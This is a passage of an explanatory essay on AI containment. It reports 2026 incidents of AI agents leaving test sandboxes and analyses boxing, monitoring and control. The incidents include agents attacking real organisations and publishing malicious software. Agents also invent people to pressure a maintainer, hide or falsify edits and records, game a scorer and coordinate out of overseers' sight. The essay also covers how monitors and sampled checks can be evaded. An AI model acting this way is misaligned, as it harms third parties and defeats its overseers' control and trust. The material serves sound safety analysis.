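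Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully verify and control a simple fixed program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses. His claim is about a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which he considers the worst case. He chose it because a method that worked there would also work in easier cases. But a method that failed there could still work well on a less capable system, and he leaves the easier cases to future work.

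Yampolskiy also holds that partial safety does not exist when humanity's survival is at stake. No box can bring the risk to zero, but one that fails once in a million tests is far safer than one that fails once in ten, and a laboratory choosing between them needs to know how often each is likely to fail. Neither his argument nor the halting problem can provide that figure, because it depends on how good the barriers are, what the AI can do and how carefully people run the test.

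## What happened when real AI agents left their test environments

By the autumn of 2026, several AI developers and a British government institute had reported agents that acted outside the limits of a test or training run. The four best-documented cases differ in whether anyone had told the agent to get out and whether a working barrier stood in its way. Both facts help in judging why the agent acted as it did.

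| Agents | Did anyone tell them to get out? | Was there a working barrier? | What they reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, at Anthropic | Yes | Yes | The internet |
| Three other Claude models, at Anthropic | No | No, by mistake | The systems of three organisations |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at the UK's AI Security Institute | No | No, the testers had opened the internet on purpose | A public software project and real people |
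| An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, at OpenAI | No | Yes, but with unknown flaws | The company Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems |

### An escape on request

Anthropic published its account of the language model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a simulated user told an early version of the model during testing to try to escape from a secured sandbox. The model reached the internet, which it was not supposed to be able to access, and emailed an Anthropic researcher.

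The model was instructed to escape, so its escape is evidence of its abilities but tells us little about whether it would choose to escape without being told to. The escape was also limited. According to a footnote in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the computer the model controlled was separate from the system that held its *weights*, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. The model did not show that it could reach its weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems, and without the weights it could not have kept itself running somewhere else.

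Futurism reports that the model also posted about its exploits, without being asked, on several public but hard-to-find websites. Perhaps it was documenting its success. An agent that wanted to stay free would have had good reason to keep quiet. In rare cases elsewhere in the tests, the model did hide its actions. After finding a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, it kept the edits out of the change history.

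### Agents that met no barrier

Anthropic's other incidents closely resemble the software test in which the engineer does not know the computer has a network connection. In July 2026 the company searched 141,006 runs of its security tests for signs that a Claude model had reached the internet. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that in six of the runs, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

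Each run was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access. But it did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

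Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry where programmers download code. It needed an email address to open an account there, and at one point it tried to raise money for a phone number so that it could get the address. Early on, it had reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the software within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems.

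An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it noticed that the system was unrelated to the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic found no sign that any of these models had deliberately tried to escape or copy itself elsewhere. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but we can't use this to estimate the chance that a model with an open connection will attack somebody, because Anthropic does not report how many runs actually had an open connection.

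The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in its security tests so that they could download tools. Between July 25 and 28, agents in these tests took what AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks and counted 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

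Most of the actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's long effort to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to try to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. One agent also posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

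No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox, but whether containment was breached depends on what the testers had allowed. They had opened the connection for downloading tools, and that permission hardly covered deceiving strangers. By that standard, this would count as a breach, as would a release obtained by persuasion.

### Agents that got through a barrier

A research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that a coding agent called ROME had connected to an outside computer during training and tried to use the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either. Mining earns money, so of these cases, this one looks most like the general pursuit of resources that Omohundro predicted. But the team published little about the agent's reasoning during the incident, so outsiders can't tell whether it had a use for the money or was repeating something from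 its training data.

OpenAI's case is far better documented. Its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a flag. Their instructions were to use only the intended flaw. Their sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could fetch software through a shared internal service.

OpenAI explains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that this service had flaws nobody knew about. Agents exploited them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. On July 19, agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

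The agents' attempts to get online had begun more than two months earlier, during training. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents that it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to get online by attacking the software service, but failed. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that it could not reach, so it left a note in the service asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own. By May 26, agents had got online, partly by using what they had learned from one another.

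The decision rule for escape attempts predicts this behavior when an agent has an impossible task, and the pattern continued in ExploitGym. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from this group, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

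### What OpenAI's agents were trying to do

Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had never approved. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

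Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking the program, so they did not need Hugging Face to get their flags. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They hoped that records stored at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI used no such scorer, so an agent could have earned full marks by handing in the flag it already had.

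Wijk and colleagues had AI systems label the motives that 100 agents expressed in writing as they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
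| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. OpenAI puts more weight on solutions and describes the agents as looking for answers online. The two accounts overlap, because an agent could want a record of someone else's attempt either to copy the answer or to see how the scorer had treated it. In both accounts, the agents wanted a passing score. The difference matters mainly for what the operators should protect, since hiding the answers would not have stopped an agent that already had its flag and was worried about the scorer.

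Jeffrey Ladish, director of the research organisation Palisade Research, believes the agents sought internet access before they had a plan for using it. The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials and the 44 that were simply exploring fit this description. Wijk and colleagues also found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. But some agents had a definite purpose from the start. The agents in May wanted particular files, and the first page that agents opened on July 8 was on a public site that tracks software bugs.

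Ladish's point matters even if it holds for only some of the agents. Internet access helps with so many tasks that an agent may seek it without first deciding what to use it for, much as the instrumental argument predicts. An operator checking the agent's plans for an intention to attack someone would find nothing at that stage.

Because of its training, the research model may not have needed a plan to leave its test environment. OpenAI reviewed that training and found that the model had increasingly probed the systems around it, and had sometimes earned reward by doing so. In one exercise, an agent had to set a particular time on a post on a practice website, but the website had no control for this. The agent took over the machine to change the time and received the reward. Turner had described how such habits could arise, and an agent that has one may try to get past a barrier simply because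 doing so has worked before.

### Whether any agent left to survive or to be free

Wijk and colleagues list seven motives, and neither survival nor freedom is among them. The OpenAI agents' conduct is also evidence against self-preservation as a motive, because many of them accepted a serious risk of ending their own runs. Some agents submitted their task in a way that might spoil their own result, to find out how the scorer worked. Others tried to crash the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If it did not, they would almost certainly fail. The agents organising these experiments recruited others that were nearly out of time, and one organiser told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

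Some volunteers hesitated. One agent with a large remaining budget worried about giving up its chance of success, then decided that its chance was already close to zero and that its sacrifice was rational. An agent that valued continuing only as a means of passing the test would behave this way. An agent that valued its own survival should have been much harder to recruit, at least if it saw the end of its run as its own end. Agents that regarded the other copies as themselves might reason differently, and a transcript would not necessarily show which view they took.

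The sacrifices also make it harder to say that each agent was only pursuing its task. The volunteers gave up whatever chance they had so that other agents could pass, although their instructions did not ask them to help anyone. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to the message board. The agents were working for a group that their operators had not created. Armstrong's argument that separate oracles would struggle to tell the same lie assumed that they could not communicate, but these agents communicated even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

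The agents acquired some of the things that Bostrom's thesis says an agent would find useful. They shared tools that would help with many tasks, gained access to more computers, and looked for ways to falsify the records on which they thought their scores depended. In June, agents also created a lasting account for themselves inside the software service. The evidence suggests that they valued the added freedom of action because it could help their scores and the other agents. Nobody has found an agent that wanted to be outside its sandbox as an end in itself.

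The other cases offer even less support for such a wish. Mythos Preview had been told to escape. In its July review, Anthropic saw no sign of a Claude model pursuing a goal of its own, even in the runs where the model realised that its target was real. AISI concludes that its agents acted to solve the challenge they had been set. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The term suits a system that fulfils a request in a way the requester never intended, but it fits the volunteers on the message board less well.

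### How much careless test design explains

There is a good case that the agents behaved normally and the testers were careless. Anthropic and Irregular unknowingly left a connection open. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its limits.

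OpenAI had more warning, but it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff who investigated traced the activity to ExploitGym agents and found them using the software service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI replaced it, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed the tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the message board meant, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

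Better instructions might have helped as well. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A hundredfold drop would still leave seven of 700 agents, though so few might never have found one another.

Carelessness explains how the agents could get out better than it explains why they went ahead. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read show that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One admitted this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. None of the agents whose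 transcripts they examined tried to alert a person. In July, a month before they read the transcripts, Fortune (2026) had suggested that OpenAI's models might not have known they were hacking. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may be right about its aim.

Some agents at AISI misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly, so faulty prompts do not explain every case there either. In Anthropic's incidents, all three models had an open connection but were told in their prompts that they had none. One stopped when it realised its target was real, but another did not. This difference suggests that an agent's training affects what it does with an opening its testers have left, though Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of three uncontrolled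 incidents.

The companies assign blame differently. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, meaning that the models' aims were not the main problem. OpenAI concluded that its own incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Each company was assessing its own model and test, but the difference in their conclusions matches a difference in the facts. OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier and knew they were exceeding their instructions, while Anthropic's had been given false information about where they were.

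For OpenAI, the two explanations also overlap. Broken training tasks gave the research model practice in getting around obstacles and sometimes rewarded it for succeeding. Careless design of those tasks therefore helped form the tendencies that the agents already had when the July test began, and a perfectly built test would not have removed them.

### What written reasoning can show about motive

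Most of this evidence about motive comes from *chains of thought*, the text that a model writes while working out what to do. The OpenAI agents tried hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their thoughts, which one of them supposed might not be logged. They also wrote openly about cheating. Such text is more credible than an explanation a model gives when asked.

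An agent's written reasoning can still mislead. If training has given an agent a habit of testing barriers, the reason it gives for testing one may not be the actual cause. Mythos 5's reasoning about the software registry is hard to interpret for this reason. The model correctly identified the danger, then found grounds for dismissing it. It may have sincerely believed it was in a simulation, or it may have settled on that belief because it allowed the task to continue. AISI faces the same difficulty and reports mixed evidence on whether its agents knew they were dealing with real people.

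The investigation at OpenAI had limits of its own. Its main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They did not have time for a detailed check of the labels behind the table of motives. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool results that the agents had faked, although every example the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

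OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, agreed the questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information. The investigators say they know of no important removals other than those they mention. The agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced their behaviour. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader argued that a neutral body should have the kind of access that American investigators get after a transport accident.

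The July tests also ran without some of the protections that customers' systems have. In particular, the testers had switched off the *classifiers*, separate programs that block dangerous requests and outputs. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence about products on sale, and AISI sees no clear indication of similar conduct outside tests. The missing classifiers matter less for judging what the models were inclined to do, because a classifier can stop an action without changing the tendency behind it. Anthropic's models had kept their safety training, and GPT-5.6 Sol was a version of a public product. But all of these agents had been told to break into something, so attacking the wrong target was a smaller step for them than it would be for an agent answering email.

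The known cases may not be typical, either. AISI noticed its incident because of unusual network traffic, and Anthropic searched specifically for internet access. An agent that left its test environment quietly and did little outside it would be easier to miss. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. METR has recorded 44 cases of agents from leading AI companies defying their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

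METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and study their training data. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI has since locked it away. With access, investigators could give the model a task it could finish, leave it a way to escape, and see whether it still left.

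## Why containment is usually judged a stopgap

Writers on AI safety were calling boxes a temporary measure long before any agent escaped one. In a 2020 overview, Bloom and Multicore reported that people in the field thought a box was unlikely to hold a human-level AI in the long term, though it might add some safety while developers built a better one. Several arguments support this judgement, some stronger than others.

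### How much use survives a narrow channel

Chalmers argued in 2010 that a box that leaks no information is impossible or pointless. People have to observe a boxed AI to learn anything from it, and each observation lets some information out. Running the AI without ever observing it would serve no purpose.

This rules out only a perfect seal, and a very narrow channel can still be useful. Ten bits are enough to single out one of 1,024 candidate drugs. If only one works, a laboratory that tests them in random order will need about 500 trials on average to find it, but only one trial to confirm a correct answer from the AI. Ten bits amount to about two letters of text, which is very little to persuade anyone with. A safety test can need only one bit, to record whether the model tried to open a connection.

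Most of the work companies want from AI needs far more than ten bits. A coding agent has to fetch libraries, run commands and deliver thousands of lines of code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a policy statement from November, rules out live internet access while the company trains its most advanced models. But once a model has passed review for internal use, OpenAI lets employees connect it to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages. That access makes the model useful to them, so strict isolation lasts for only part of its working life. A box would therefore be a temporary measure even if no model ever broke out of one.

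Isolation also holds back research while it lasts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the stronger sandboxes the company began building after the Hugging Face attack, and reports "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### A captive who thinks faster than its keepers

In 1993, Vinge imagined a prisoner confined to a house with only limited data access to the outside, whose masters think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

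The masters are less helpless than the speed ratio suggests. Five years for the prisoner are about two and a half minutes for them, enough to read a page or two. The prisoner can spend years on every sentence but gets hardly any replies to learn from, so it must predict which advice the masters will follow mostly from what it already knows about them. An AI trained on a large part of human writing may know enough to do this. But its operators control the hardware and can slow it down, and the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed.

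An AI with better ideas than people would be harder to contain than one that only thought faster. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the core difficulty is "superhuman strategies", meaning plans for gaining power that people could not have thought of, or could not recognise as harmful as they unfolded. Designers cannot deliberately block a route they cannot imagine, and a guard will not stop something that looks innocent. Carlsmith quotes Bostrom's verdict on a boxed superintelligence, "sooner or later, it will out", and considers such strategies the main reason people who work on alignment have traditionally been sceptical of boxing.

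The argument that containment is a stopgap assumes that barriers improve more slowly than the AI systems they contain. That would be very likely if only people built the barriers, but OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. Whether this makes containment more than a stopgap depends on whether the defending models can be trusted, which is also a problem for Carlsmith's analysis.

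### Many sessions in the same box

Small risks add up over many test sessions, as they do over a gatekeeper's many conversations. When each session carries an independent 0.1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in *n* sessions is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This comes to about 10% after 100 sessions, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99.9% after 10,000. Developers can quickly run that many sessions. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), evaluators run tests of hacking ability many thousands of times, and these tests favour models that persist and look for ways around obstacles. A clean record is also weak reassurance, because a rare failure may not have appeared yet, just as a random check of an oracle's answers can miss a rare lie.

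Repairs help much more when operators make them after near misses instead of waiting for a breach. If operators fix the box only after a breach, the chance of a first breach in 1,000 sessions is still 63%, because nothing prompts a repair before then. In a box whose inner layer fails in one session in ten, and whose outer layer then fails one time in a hundred, the chance of a breach is again 0.1% per session. Without repairs, the inner layer would fail about 100 times in 1,000 sessions. If operators notice and repair each failure, and each repair halves the inner layer's failure rate, it will fail only about six times, and the chance of a breach falls from 63% to about 6%.

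In 2026, developers did not always notice containment failures. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress pointed out in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the company's three incidents happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the office found nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

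Fixing known flaws does not guarantee that no others remain. After the July attack, OpenAI held back some of its larger training runs while it set stricter security requirements, and restarted one on August 28. On September 20 another model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company reacted far faster than it had in the summer, but only after its new barriers had failed.

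New models can also undo the benefit of repairs. If five successive models each run 200 sessions in the same box, and the chance of a breach per session starts at 0.1% and doubles with each model, the chance of at least one breach in the 1,000 sessions is 99.8%. Operators would have to offset each doubling by halving the failure rate to keep the risk at 0.1% per session, and the overall chance of a breach would still be 63%.

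The calculation changes again if the sessions are not independent. If nine boxes in ten have no flaw a model can find, and the tenth has one that the model finds in 1% of sessions, the average chance of a breach is still 0.1% per session. But running 1,000 sessions in a single box carries only about a 10% chance of any breach, because that box is probably sound. Sessions without a breach are also evidence that the box is sound. After 100 of them, the chance that it is the flawed one drops from 10% to about 4%. That inference fails if the model is waiting for a better moment, or if a more capable model replaces it.

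If failures are correlated across sessions, a breach is less likely but worse, since a flawed box will leak about ten times in 1,000 sessions instead of once. Agents that share what they find, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face, make breaches cluster even more.

### Other developers, and conduct outside the box

A laboratory's box confines only that laboratory's AI. A competitor can run an equally capable model with weaker barriers, and anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose weights are public. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes that no company, industry or government can meet the challenge alone, and asks for mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI also wants international standards, and BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports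 that the company wants the discussions to cover both open and closed models. A company that already pays for strict safeguards would gain commercially if its competitors had to pay for them too, but it could still be right about the problem.

Containing one model does not constrain other developers, but neither does training one model to behave well, so this objection to containment in particular is weaker than it looks. However, a trustworthy model could defend computer networks directly against another developer's escaped model, while a model in a strict box could only advise the people who defend them.

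A more specific objection is that good behaviour in a box may not continue outside it. One model may stay in its box because it is disposed to follow rules, while another has a goal that escaping would serve but predicts that an attempt would fail. Operators will see the same behaviour from both, but releasing the second model removes the reason it behaved well.

Tests have missed some problems. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as that seen in its summer incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks that failed in new ways once employees began to use it. OpenAI suspended access, built tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

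Neither company reports that a model hid its intentions during the tests. A simpler explanation for what the tests missed is that they did not include the situations in which the models went wrong. Developers can add such situations, and Anthropic has since added a hacking exercise with a deliberate configuration error and no permitted solution. Such a test gives the model an apparent opportunity to leave, so operators learn more if it stays. The test would not work on a model that behaved well because it recognised the opportunity as a test.

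### A place to test and repair

Despite these arguments, boxes are still useful while nobody knows how a model will behave. Babcock and colleagues agree that containment is not a long-term solution, but they regard it as a tool for testing and developing AI with more robust safety properties. Two such properties are *value learning*, which means programming an AI to find out what people value and to promote it, and *corrigibility*, which means that the AI helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. An AI with both properties would not need a box. But experience with software suggests that developers are very unlikely to get either right at the first attempt, so they need a box for their early attempts.

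Tripwires depend on the box as well, because its internal boundaries are what keep the AI from finding and disabling them.

Anthropic ran the kind of experiment that Babcock and colleagues had in mind. It trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated, or could have cheated, to earn reward. It then tested the model in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. Another language model made up the result of every action, so the trained model could not reach any real system. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies, and it would also tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far.

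The result supports the suspicion that rewarding cheating during training can make a model willing to carry out long series of harmful actions. Anthropic does not think this is the only cause of the incidents, but it gives developers something to fix. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as rewards that a model could get by cheating. A stronger sandbox would not have fixed any of these problems.

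Bostrom recommends containment as a supplement to motivation selection. He considers it useful mainly while developers are still working on the AI's motives.

### The case for relying on containment more

Some people want to give containment a much larger role. Stuart Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if people knew superintelligence was only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and tightly limited answers rather than a general-purpose agent. Other defenders argue that isolation is a clear engineering goal, while shaping an AI's values may take decades. They add that a partly effective box still gives people more time, but a partly aligned superintelligence might be a catastrophe. If companies won't accept the loss of usefulness, governments could require containment, as they require safety measures at nuclear power stations.

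Defenders of containment are right that isolation is easier to inspect than alignment. An official can check whether a computer has a network cable but cannot check as easily what a model values. Their contrast between partial containment and partial alignment is less convincing, because partly successful alignment also prevents harm. It may have done so when one of Anthropic's models realised that its target was real and stopped. A partly effective box gives people more time, but how much that helps depends on what they do before the box fails.

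Carlsmith says that an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option beats its best cooperative one. Essentially the same rule applies to escape attempts, so operators can discourage them by making rogue options less promising or cooperation more rewarding. They can restrict the rogue options by limiting the AI's capabilities or making its environment more secure.

Limiting an AI's capabilities is the first containment method to fail as systems become more advanced. Developers can measure what a model is able to do, try to predict it from the model's size and training data, and sometimes remove particular knowledge. But a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at every cognitive task, so nobody can build one that lacks skill at hacking or persuasion. Developers could still try to keep that skill below the level of the systems defending against it.

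Strengthening the environment could in principle work even against a superintelligence. Carlsmith expects this to require help of superhuman quality, either to find and close escape routes in advance or to recognise an escape attempt in progress. He borrows Greenblatt and colleagues' distinction between trusted and untrusted help. People can assume that trusted helpers, such as humans and very weak AI systems, are not scheming against them, but they cannot assume this about a second copy of the AI they are guarding. They could test the copy by giving it fabricated bad outputs and checking that it reports them, but a superintelligent overseer might find ways to collude that no such test reveals. If trusted helpers cannot be combined into something good enough, the remaining option is to rely on untrusted ones, which Carlsmith calls "extremely dicey".

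Two practical problems also affect weaker systems. One is that overseers may not be able to check everything. If they check a random 90% of actions, a plan that needs ten actions has a one-in-ten-billion chance of avoiding every check, but a plan that needs only one has a one-in-ten chance. The other is delay. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and if they couldn't, OpenAI expected them to pause the work. In one of Anthropic's incidents, fifteen outside systems ran a model's malicious software within about an hour. By November, OpenAI could halt a research model within 35 seconds of an order to stop, not counting the time needed to decide on the order.

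Carlsmith considers these problems less fundamental because automated overseers can check more, and faster, if developers give them enough computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company in a close race may find that hard to accept, but it is feasible.

On this account, containment is best used with AI systems that could not disempower humanity given the precautions in place but could still greatly improve people's ability to deal with what comes next. Such systems might help build the trusted oversight that stronger ones will need, which gives the idea of buying time a specific purpose. Carlsmith acknowledges that AI's uneven abilities complicate this. A model that is no better than its operators at most things may be much better at finding flaws in their software. He concludes that restricting options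 is most promising for systems short of superintelligence, and that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, people will probably also need a mature science of controlling motives.

### Where laboratories put containment after the summer of 2026

Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. The company has added a program that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It now asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before every test, and to have the model try to escape under supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers should also confirm that the task has a solution, and tell the model not to use the internet rather than telling it that it has no access. These last two measures address the impossible tasks and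 false statements that contributed to the year's incidents.

Anthropic had to modify the blocking program for use in training so that models would not learn to evade it. The gridworld agent that avoided the shortcut only when its supervisor was watching showed the same problem.

Anthropic has also changed its explanation of its own incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it named two alignment failures alongside the security lapse. The models had reasoned their way to convenient beliefs and had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company wrote that containment and monitoring "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place".

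OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes a more formal process in which developers must document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the document would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than an aircraft's or a reactor's.

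Containment is one of three technical parts of the document, along with alignment training and monitoring, according to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The guidelines also ask researchers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. A colleague who did not help write the document must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and any senior leader who reviews it can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. That rule would not have applied in June, when staff investigated an alarm and let the test continue.

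OpenAI's November policy weights safeguards differently at different stages. During training, when the company knows least about a model's aims, it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring, though it says the Hugging Face incident showed that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. Alignment and controls on the whole system become more important as a model gains wider access. OpenAI's safety overview for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, calls alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour. The company acted on this in September, when it cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests had found more deception and more overstepping of its instructions, problems that a better sandbox would not have fixed.

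In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi judges that the September guidelines would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice if fully carried out, but is not sure they would be enough. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company follows them. Its chief executive promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and in November it appointed assessors from four outside organisations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Employees were the first to see the agents' message board in June,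 and an assessor with such limited access might never have heard about it.
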